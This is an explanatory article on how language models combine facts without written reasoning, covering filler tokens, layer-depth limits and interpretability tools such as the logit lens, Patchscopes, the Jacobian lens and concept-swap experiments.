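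Those figures overstate how clearly the numbers themselves stand out. When Brauer and colleagues left only numbers in the list, the success rate for DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums fell from 82% to 36%. The full list also contained words such as the names of elements, which helped the second model pick out the right numbers. The equations use made-up variable names and random numbers, so they provided no such context, but the correct value was still among the top two numbers 82% of the time without a second model.

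Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on what is stored at these positions. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then took the information that later positions would read from the filler in one question and put it into the other. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The model therefore uses the contents of the filler positions, but its answer usually didn't switch, perhaps because it could still read the original question.

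Where the numbers are stored also matters. In sums of two facts with 50 filler dots, replacing the contents of only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable had 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler region. Replacing the other 41 had little effect.

Filler seems to give the network more room to compute at each layer without adding to the number of steps it can take in sequence, so it does not seem to work like a hidden chain of thought. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 solves the system of equations at the answer position, with early steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 dots, the steps keep the same order by layer but spread out across the dots. When the model reasons in writing, each value appears just before the model writes it down. Brauer and colleagues compared these patterns by eye on a single task.

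### Why a later fact has to wait

A standard network runs each layer only once per forward pass. In the Pushkin question, it therefore can't look up the 37th state until some layer has produced 37, and it can't look up the state flower until a later layer has produced Nebraska.

The network also has to store each fact at a layer where it can still use it. Suppose it stores the order of the states only in layer 20 but doesn't produce 37 until layer 25. It then can't go back to layer 20 to look up the state, even though it could easily answer a direct question about the 37th state. Biran and colleagues (2024) found evidence of second hops that begin too late (see the next section).

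Filler tokens don't remove this limit. They could still help with a chain of steps if the extra positions make the network more likely to retrieve an early fact in time for the later steps to use it, but that is a guess.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that standard architectures cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without a chain of thought. The longest sequence they can complete without one depends on how many layers each step needs, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

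Independent facts are easier to combine because the network can look them up at the same time. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out the steps, and proposed two test questions. The first asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

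Gao's second question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, since 76 + 6 = 82. The network has to finish the addition early enough to use the result to look up the element. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without.

Greenblatt then tested larger sets of similar questions:

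| Model | Sum of two facts | Element whose atomic number is that sum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with five copies of the question | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 89.0% | 36.0% |

These models can easily name an element when given its atomic number directly, so most of the difference must come from having to name the element after doing the addition. The second set doesn't include atomic numbers among the facts to be added, but this is unlikely to matter much, since Opus 4.5 scored about the same on sums with and without them.

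Models also get worse at adding numbers without writing out the steps as the list gets longer. Greenblatt's longest questions ask for the sum of ten numerical facts, such as Kurosawa's age at death and California's number of seats in the House of Representatives. Models were better at adding a given number of facts than at following a chain with that many hops, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. On sums of six facts, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, even though the median total was 288.

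Near misses like these suggest another reason why chains are harder. A sum that is off by one is nearly right, but if the network then has to look up the element with that atomic number, the same error gives it the wrong element, such as bismuth instead of lead.

### Eight hops in three rounds

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed that a transformer can follow a chain of links in its prompt without taking a separate step for each hop. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops.

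Suppose a prompt lists who reports to whom in a company: Hal reports to Ida, Gus to Hal, Finn to Gus, Eve to Finn, Dan to Eve, Cleo to Dan, Ben to Cleo, and Ann to Ben. Finding the person eight levels above Ann by going up one manager at a time would take eight lookups in a row. But each fact has its own place in the prompt, and the network can work on all eight at once.

At the start, Ann's position holds the name of her manager, Ben. In the first round, attention finds Ben's position and copies the name stored there, Cleo. Ann's position now holds the name of the person two levels above her. The other positions have done the same, so Cleo's position holds Eve. In the second round, Ann's position copies Eve from Cleo's, so it now holds the name of the person four levels above Ann. In the third, it copies Ida from Eve's position.

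| | Ann's position | Cleo's position | Eve's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (one level up) | Ben | Dan | Finn |
| After round 1 (two levels) | Cleo | Eve | Gus |
| After round 2 (four levels) | Eve | Gus | Ida |
| After round 3 (eight levels) | Ida | | |

The distance doubles each round, so sixteen hops take four rounds and a thousand take about ten. Each round needs at least one layer. The order of the list matters because each position can't attend to later ones. If Ann's line came before Ben's, her position couldn't read his. Repeating the list would help, since every line in the second copy comes after the entire first copy.

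Models do much better when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, for example one listing the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It had done worse than Opus 4 when it had to rely on memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a lookup task with up to ten hops. Neither result shows that either model uses doubling, since a large network may have enough layers to follow these chains one hop at a time.

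A network also has to learn any such method in training. The largest models in *Physics of Language Models* have many more layers than two hops require, but they got only about half of the two-hop questions right, even with all the facts in the prompt. According to the paper, three-hop reasoning would probably need even larger training runs.

Doubling may not work for facts that the network has to recall from its weights. In the company example, the network can connect Cleo to Eve before anything has led it to Cleo, because Cleo's line is in the prompt. The Pushkin question contains no line about Nebraska, so the network has to recall the state's flower from its weights, which it ordinarily does only once something in the activations stands for Nebraska. To save a step, it would have to connect "37th state" to "goldenrod" before knowing that the number is 37, which means preparing similar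 connections for many other states. It could also have learned the connection directly in training, but that would be a shortcut.

If so, recalling a chain of facts takes roughly one stage of layers per hop. Models could still improve without becoming much deeper, by completing each lookup in fewer layers or by storing the same fact at several depths. Something like this may already have happened, since Redwood Research's measure of sequential computation has risen only a little in recent years for openly available models, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about six times as high as GPT-4 on Greenblatt's two-hop questions.

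## How can an intermediate concept be read inside a model?

To answer the Pushkin question without writing out its reasoning, a model must represent Nebraska in its activations. An activation is an unlabeled list of thousands of numbers, so researchers need a way to translate it into words. The best-known methods use the model's own output step, which turns the last layer's activation into a score for each token.

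### The logit lens

In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist described the simplest of these methods, the logit lens, on the forum LessWrong. (Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.) The logit lens takes the activation h from some layer and position, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the output step directly:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here, norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output step, and W_U is the fixed matrix used in that step. Each token has its own row in W_U, and each row is a direction in the space of activations. The score for "spider" is high when the activation points in that token's direction. The scores show which token the model would produce if the later layers added nothing.

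*J-Space* reports logit lens results for the spider prompt in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. In the lower layers, the top words were tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens relies on a direction meaning the same thing at every layer. This is roughly true near the output, but earlier layers can encode a concept along a direction that the output step doesn't associate with the word. If "spider" is missing from an early readout, the network may not have computed the concept yet, or it may have encoded it along a direction that the lens doesn't decode as "spider".

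### Evidence for each hop

In 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used the logit lens to look for each hop separately. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as the mother of a song's singer, and ran them on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The entity recall score measures the first hop. It is the log probability that the logit lens gives to "Stevie", the first token of the singer's name, when applied to the activation at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'". The score means little by itself, so it is compared with the score for a changed prompt. The change replaces either the song with someone else's, such as "Thriller", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the network works out who sang "Superstition", the score for "Stevie" should be higher with the original description more than half the time, which is the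 rate expected by chance.

When the song changed, it was higher at the best layer in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest. When the relation changed, the figures were 63% and 76%.

The 71% comes from the smallest model's last layer, where the score is the model's probability of writing "Stevie" next. A name can easily follow such a description in ordinary text, so some of the effect may be next-word prediction rather than a step towards naming the mother. That explanation works less well for the changed relation, because the smallest model's figure there peaked at layer 20 of 32.

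For the second hop, they tested whether the model used what it had recalled. They nudged the activation in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They compared the full probability distributions over the next token, so the test works even when the model can't name the mother. The output moved closer in at most 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest (chance is again 50%). Both tests succeeded for about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

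The rates behind these averages vary widely between types of question. For the largest model, the first-hop rate exceeded 80% for 38 of the 52 types, but the second-hop rate exceeded 80% for only five. One of those five types was questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, for which the second-hop rate was above 80% at all three model sizes.

The models may really have been worse at the second hop, which would fit the wrong answers that give Denmark instead of its capital. But the second test is also harder to pass. The first requires only that "Stevie" be more readable than in a comparison prompt, even if hundreds of other words rank higher. The second requires that a nudge at one layer and one position, along a direction taken from the logit lens, improve the final answer. The nudge may do nothing if the network represents Stevie Wonder along another direction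 or has already passed the information on. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues therefore say their figures may be a lower bound.

Only the first hop improved with model size, which suggested a possible limit of current architectures or pretraining. Recent models' scores on questions with three or more hops make a fixed limit on the second hop unlikely.

### Where does each hop take place?

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each hop happens. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the intermediate concept and Yoko Ono as the answer. They started with 82,020 two-hop prompts and tested six Llama and Pythia models. For each model, they dropped the prompts it could answer with part of the first hop left out (here, either the song or the word "performer").

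Researchers have also used Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. This method gets the model to describe its own activation. Researchers copy an activation from the question into a second prompt, which lists a few names, such as Syria and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder. The copied activation replaces the placeholder's, and the model continues the pattern by writing a name and a description. Patchscopes can produce whole names, and it found intermediate concepts in early layers where the logit lens didn't rank them near the top.

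In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate concept was readable at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") in 49% of the questions that the model answered correctly. It first became readable at about layer 8 on average. The answer was readable at the last word of the prompt in 71% of cases, first at about layer 17. In the other five models, the intermediate concept also became readable at an earlier layer than the answer. Biran and colleagues then blocked attention between the two positions and read what arrived at the last word. They found signs that information moves from the end of the first hop to the last word, mostly in the middle layers.

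Patchscopes may place the first hop at too early a layer, because the model processes the copied activation through more layers before it writes anything. Those extra layers could produce "John Lennon" from an activation that encodes only "the performer of Imagine".

If the first hop finishes late, the second can use only the facts that the upper layers can look up. To test whether this explains some failures, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong despite knowing both facts. They recorded an activation at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at an earlier layer in the same position. This let earlier layers process the later result. This technique, back-patching, produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the position.

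Those percentages count a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer network has 780 such pairs, so some repairs may have happened by chance. Biran and colleagues say back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

In four of the six models, the intermediate concept first became readable later on failed questions than on successful ones, but in the other two slightly earlier. A late first hop therefore probably explains only some of the failures. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou divide the recall of a single fact into four stages and find that failures on multi-hop questions often stem from the last one, which they call relation attribute extraction.

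### The Jacobian lens, step by step

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens first converts an activation into the form the last layer uses, then applies the same output step as the logit lens.

To find the translation, researchers measure how the later layers respond to small changes. If they change one number in the activation at "webs" by a tiny amount and run the rest of the network, the numbers in the final layer's activations shift slightly, both at "webs" and at the later position "is". The Jacobian is a matrix of these effects for one pair of positions. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final activation changes as the j-th number of the earlier activation changes. Multiplying this matrix by any small change to the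 earlier activation gives approximately the resulting change in the final activation. Researchers calculate the entries with backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, so they don't have to try out each change.

A single Jacobian describes one prompt and one pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues compute Jacobians for 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. They average over the prompts, over the position of the earlier activation, and over the positions where its effects appear, which can be the same position or any later one:

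J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

E stands for the average, and the fraction is the Jacobian. The result is one matrix for each layer, which researchers need to compute only once per model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final activation actually comes from the second-to-last layer by default, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. To read an activation h, the J-lens multiplies it by J before the output step:

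J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

An example with only two dimensions, leaving out the normalisation, shows the difference. Suppose an activation is h = (1, 0), and the output step reads "spider" along the direction (0, 1). The logit lens compares the two directly:

logit lens score = (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0

Now suppose that the later layers, on average, turn vectors by 90 degrees anticlockwise. J then turns (1, 0) into (0, 1):

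J-lens score = (0, 1) · J(1, 0) = (0, 1) · (0, 1) = 1

The activation contained the information about "spider", but along a direction that the output step doesn't decode as "spider". Every token has a direction at every layer, called its J-lens vector. For "spider" at this layer, it is (1, 0). Researchers can also use these vectors to change an activation, which is how they swapped "spider" for "ant" and changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

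### Why average over so many prompts?

A Jacobian computed from the spider prompt alone would mix the model's general tendency to output "spider" with how it uses that concept in this question. Strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely here because the prompt asks about legs, but it might make "cobweb" more likely in a story about a haunted house.

Averaging a direction's effects over many prompts keeps the effects it has in most of them and nearly removes those it has in only a few. Suppose that strengthening the "spider" direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in each of a hundred prompts, but raises the score of "8" by 2 in just one of them and has no effect on it in the others. The average effect is then 0.5 on "spider" and only 0.02 on "8".

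A model can be ready to say a word without being about to say it. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that they might implant a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while Claude was reading the user's message. Claude used the word only when it named the thought, not at the start of its reply. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the implanted one in most trials.

### Why not train a lens to predict the answer?

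The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, also learns a translation for each layer. It is trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. That is useful for forecasting what a model will write, but the model won't write the intermediate concept in a two-hop question.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a prompt with Mars as the intermediate concept and "red" as the answer. They number layers as percentages of the model's depth.

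| Lens | Translation before the output step | Top words at successive layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | Trained to match the final prediction | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| J-lens | Average effect on final activations | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens ranks the model's eventual answer above the intermediate concept "Mars", which appears in some of its readouts. In early layers, its better predictions come almost entirely from a fixed term that it adds to every activation, so they hardly depend on the activation itself.

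The comparison also covered six sets of prompts for which the researchers knew the intermediate concept in advance. The concept counted as found if a lens ranked it high enough at any layer, a fairly lenient test for all three lenses. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was large for multilingual questions, arithmetic and rhymes, but modest for two-hop questions. The logit lens is therefore still useful for studying latent reasoning, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same content in later layers.

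A lens can read a concept accurately without finding the direction that the model uses. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction found by either of the other lenses. This also supports the suspicion that Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues understated the second hop by nudging along logit lens directions.

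### The J-space

The J-lens has a vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives it more vectors than an activation has dimensions. Some mixture of these vectors can reproduce almost any activation, and usually many mixtures can, so we would learn little about which concepts are active by listing every vector in one of them.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore add together only a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built this way. For a real activation, an algorithm looks for the closest match in the J-space, and whatever the match leaves out lies outside the J-space.

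The limit of 25 comes from adding J-lens vectors one at a time until the next one improves the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25 vectors. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because one idea can activate several word directions. After the model read the single word "shark" in a list, the readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "submarine". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far were readable at any one comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer.

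The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations (how much they differ across texts and positions). Most of the variance comes from other information, including grammar and bookkeeping. A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the answer.

J-lens readouts are meaningful mainly in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model is about to write. In one test, Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then switched in later layers to "edly", the rest of the word.

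The J-lens readouts from early layers are mostly noise, either because these layers contain no concepts that the model could put into words or because the lens can't read them there. To check whether anything in the model changes at the 38% mark, Gurnee and colleagues ran a test that doesn't depend on the J-lens. They blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about the 38% mark, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other.

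This suggests that the boundary is real, but the layers before it may still contain intermediate concepts. Biran and colleagues could read such concepts in Llama 2 13B from about layer 8 of 40, or 20% of the way through. The difference may come from the models or from the extra processing that Patchscopes allows.

### What the J-lens can miss

The J-lens has one vector per token, but many intermediate concepts are several tokens long. When the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the closest it could show was the fragment "phot". This is a serious limitation for two-hop questions, where the intermediate concept is often a person's name.

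Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words to handle concepts that span several tokens. Claude writes short passages that lead up to a word without using it, and the researchers average the model's activations just before the word would appear. They then adjust this average to emphasize what distinguishes that word from others. On 126 multi-hop prompts, the J-lens did much worse as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. However, the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does, and researchers must choose its vocabulary in advance.

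A readout is also just a list of words, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

### False positives

A word can also appear in a readout when the model isn't using the concept to reach its answer. "Whale" after "shark" is probably just a related word. Other concepts can appear because the prompt mentioned them. When Claude was told to ignore a topic while copying an unrelated sentence, the topic still appeared in some trials, though less often than when Claude was told to think about it. The topic almost never appeared without either instruction, so the J-lens doesn't seem to produce specific concepts at random.

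A concept in the readout can correctly describe the text and still be irrelevant to the task. For example, "Spanish" appears in the readout while Claude continues a Spanish passage, but replacing it with "French" doesn't change the language Claude writes in.

Researchers may also see what they expect. As *J-Space* points out, a list containing "spider" looks convincing partly because the reader already knows the intended answer. A reader who looks at several words at each of dozens of layers has many chances to find one that fits.

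### What does the J-lens detect?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the J-lens as a forecast of a model's average final activation, from the current position onwards, based on one earlier activation. Ordinary regression would give the matrix for the best linear forecast. J is instead an average of local slopes, and the two matrices are not generally the same.

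The curve y = x³ shows why. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope of the curve is 1, but the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.6. If x follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), both slopes are 3. By Stein's lemma, the two slopes are equal for any reasonably well-behaved function of Gaussian data. If activations were Gaussian, J would therefore be the best linear forecast of what comes next.

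Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and the later layers are not linear. Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that they shrink in layers closer to the output. This could explain why readouts from early layers are so noisy.

They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Some of the strongest effects are on the same position or a nearby one, and these mainly concern the next token. Others involve a few key positions that affect many later ones or receive information from many earlier ones. Although the J-lens averages over everything the model might say later, its readouts mostly reflect these two kinds of effect.

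One test used a J-lens built from only the strongest 20% of position pairs. The measure was the number of combinations of layer and position where an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. Across six kinds of task, the average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1, but for two-hop questions it stayed about the same (16.6 and 16.4). Leaving out effects on the same position also made little difference to two-hop questions (16.8), while keeping only those effects lowered the count to 13.3. This suggests that effects on later positions matter more for reading intermediate concepts in two-hop questions, though the evidence comes from one fairly small model.

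Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, dispute the Gaussian assumption. Transformer activations contain a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so they are far from a bell curve. Ostrow and colleagues also show that an average Jacobian can look quite different from any of the Jacobians that go into it. Instead of treating J as a forecast, they split the strength with which it responds to a direction into three factors:

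strength = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the direction's effect on the final activations. Lag coherence is close to 1 if the effect is similar at different later positions, and close to 0 if the effects cancel out. The general topic of a document is likely to have high lag coherence, unlike the part of speech, which changes from word to word. Context coherence measures the same kind of agreement across different texts. The direction's strength is the product of these three quantities. A direction with a magnitude of 2 and both coherences at 0.9 has a strength of 1.62, while one with a magnitude of 5 and coherences of 0.5 and 0.2 has a strength of 0.5. J therefore gives more weight to the first, even though its effects are smaller.

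Whether a direction stands out in the J-lens does not depend on how much of the variance it accounts for. This is consistent with the J-space accounting for at most 10% of the variance.

In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones. They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences governed by three hidden variables. They varied how long a variable persisted or how fast it changed, and in almost every run they correctly predicted the order in which the J-lens would rank the variables.

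If they are right, "spider" should be easy to read when the network keeps it available across several positions and uses it similarly in many texts. The lens could miss a concept that the network computes for a single lookup, or uses in an unusual way, even if the answer depends on it. A word's absence from the readout is therefore only weak evidence that the model took a shortcut. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the J-lens that weight effects differently by distance. In their artificial task, these variants picked out faster-changing variables that the ordinary J-lens ranks low.

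## Does changing the intermediate concept change the answer?

If a model uses "Texas" to work out the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing Texas with California inside the network should change its answer from Austin to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues tried this in 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They first had to find Texas in the network without the J-lens, which did not exist yet.

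### The Dallas prompt

A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers couldn't just look for a Texas neuron. They trained a substitute for the model's feedforward blocks. The substitute has 30 million units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many features respond to one recognisable concept. Researchers label a feature by reading examples of text that activate it.

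An attribution graph shows how the features produce the answer to one particular prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and an arrow from one node to another stands for a direct effect. A full graph is too large to read, so researchers remove the parts that contribute little and group similar features by hand. In simplified form, the graph for the Dallas prompt has these paths:

Dallas → Texas → say "Austin"

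capital → say a capital → say "Austin"

Dallas → say "Austin"

The path through Texas and the request for a capital both lead to "Austin", as one would expect if the model takes two steps. The model also uses a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

The graph describes the substitute model, which only approximates Claude. The substitute copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, and "error nodes" represent whatever the features do not reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

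To find features for California, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for places that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

The shortcut from Dallas to Austin doesn't pass through Texas, so it should still have favoured "Austin" after the replacement. The path through Texas evidently outweighed it. But the researchers chose the strength of the intervention, and they suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which goes further than switching them off. The experiment is good evidence that the model can take its answer from the state represented in its activations, but it doesn't measure how much each path contributes when nobody intervenes.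 The prompt is also one of the method's successes, and attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Exchanging two concepts

The spider experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a gentler intervention, the swap. In its basic form, researchers don't have to choose a strength, because the swap exchanges the strengths that two concepts already have in an activation h:

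new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the J-lens vectors for two words, such as "spider" and "ant". The two numbers in c give the amount of each vector in the activation, and σ swaps these numbers.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (3, 0.5, 2). The vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0, 1, 0). These directions are perpendicular and have a length of 1, so the two strengths are simply the first two numbers of h:

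c = (3, 0.5)

σ(c) − c = (0.5, 3) − (3, 0.5) = (−2.5, 2.5)

new h = (3, 0.5, 2) + (−2.5, 2.5, 0) = (0.5, 3, 2)

"Ant" is now as strong as "spider" was before. The 2, which stands for everything else in the activation, stays the same.

In real models, the vectors for different words overlap. If the vector for "ant" were (0.6, 0.8, 0), its dot product with an activation of (3, 0, 2) would be 1.8, even though the activation contains only "spider". Gurnee and colleagues therefore calculate c with a pseudoinverse, which finds the mixture of the two word vectors that best matches the activation. In this example, c is 3 for "spider" and 0 for "ant".

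### Rhymes, opposites and choices

Swapping "spider" and "ant" at every token position changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". Swaps can also change a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When "fight" and "light" were swapped, the model ended the line with "morning light". It wrote "morning" before the rhyme, so the planned word must have influenced an earlier one.

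Lindsey and colleagues tested where in the text a model's plan for a rhyme takes effect. In their couplet about a rabbit, they tried to replace the planned rhyme with "green" at one token after another, but only the change at the line break made a difference. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they studied, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some plans.

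Swapping English words also changed an answer given in Chinese. When the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answered with the Chinese character for "big". The J-lens readout included the English words "big" and "bigger", along with "Chinese". Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long". The model apparently works out the opposite in a form that several languages share and then puts it into Chinese. However, "big" is a translation of the answer, so this case is weaker evidence for a separate intermediate concept than the spider example.

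In the last case, the model had to choose between A and B. It saw a series of earlier choices that ended in A, and read that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and reply with a single letter. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but the J-lens strongly showed only the one that suited the outcome, with words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the directions for each prompt's strategy with those from the other prompt. The answer changed from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad one.

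With only two possible answers, a disrupted model could easily give the other letter. The reversal in both directions rules out an intervention that only favours one letter, but the spider swap is more convincing because far more answers were possible.

### How often do swaps work?

Gurnee and colleagues also tested swaps on 50 two-hop factual prompts, replacing each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

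These rates are strong evidence that the models use the intermediate concept, because merely disrupting a model's computation would rarely produce the right answer for a randomly chosen replacement concept. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions worked substantially less often on all three models.

The 50 intermediate concepts are all single-token words, which suits the J-lens. The "ant" vector might partly encode "6", a concern Gurnee and colleagues address by comparing the layers where different swaps take effect (see the next section).

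### One swap, many questions

If later layers use "France" as a concept, the same swap should work for any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues took prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and made the same swap of France for China in the model's internal representation each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category. Each question had 12 combinations of original and replacement, making 192 trials. The swap succeeded in 76 of them (40%). At double strength, which means subtracting and adding twice as much, it succeeded in 101 (53%). The earlier example would then become (−2, 5.5, 2) instead of (0.5, 3, 2).

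Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, sometimes with months, rarely with animals, and in none of the 48 trials with number words. Excluding countries lowers the overall success rate from 40% to 24%.

A vector for China that contained "Beijing" could explain the new capital, but not the new language and continent. A vector that favours everything connected with China could explain all three, if each question then selects the right kind of word. This explanation is close to the parallel account, so the reuse of a concept doesn't settle whether the model works in steps. These prompts also name the country outright, so they test how the model uses a concept it has just read rather than one it has to infer.

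### Does the J-space matter more than the rest?

The J-space accounts for only a small part of an activation, and a concept such as China also affects the rest. To find out which part the model uses in two-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues needed a representation of each concept that didn't come from the J-lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that imply the country through different clues and ask different things about it. They then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts, which left the part specific to China.

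They split this vector into a J-space part, built from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. They then exchanged one concept's vector, or just one part of it, for another's in 90 two-hop prompts:

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
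| J-space part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

Exchanging the J-space part worked more than twice as often as exchanging the much larger remainder, which succeeded 28% of the time. The remainder's effect may have been indirect, because a later layer could read the changed remainder and write the new concept into the J-space. To block this route, the researchers held the J-space strengths for the original concept at the values they had in a normal run. The remainder's success rate then fell to 6%.

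Holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept in place. If the researchers change the remainder from China to France, it conflicts with the J-space, which still contains China at full strength. The 6% means that the remainder rarely determines the answer when the two conflict, which is a weaker finding than that it has no effect. But in the basic comparison, exchanging either part creates this kind of conflict, because the other part keeps the original concept, and the J-space part determines the answer much more often.

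The difference is even larger when the model only has to name a concept. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Exchanging J-lens vectors put the replacement among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. Exchanging only the J-space part of a concept's averaged vector did so in 59% of trials. Exchanging the remainder did so in 5%, and in none when the researchers also held the J-space fixed. The remainder therefore seems to matter more for reasoning with a concept than for naming it, although the two experiments built their vectors differently.

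Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" described by one theory of consciousness, in which many brain processes share a small amount of information. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda concludes that the J-space clearly picks out something significant inside models, whether or not the comparison holds.

### What do the failures mean?

A swap can fail even when the model uses the intermediate concept, so we can't conclude from the 70% success rate on Sonnet 4.5 that the model answered the other 30% of questions through shortcuts.

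One reason swaps fail is that they only exchange the two concepts' existing strengths. If "spider" has a strength of 0.6 and "ant" 0.5, exchanging them hardly changes the activation. In the 192 trials, success depended strongly on how closely the original activation matched the J-lens vector for the concept. Countries matched best and number words worst. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new answer had often moved up the ranking. This is consistent with a push in the right direction that was too weak, as are the extra successes at double strength.

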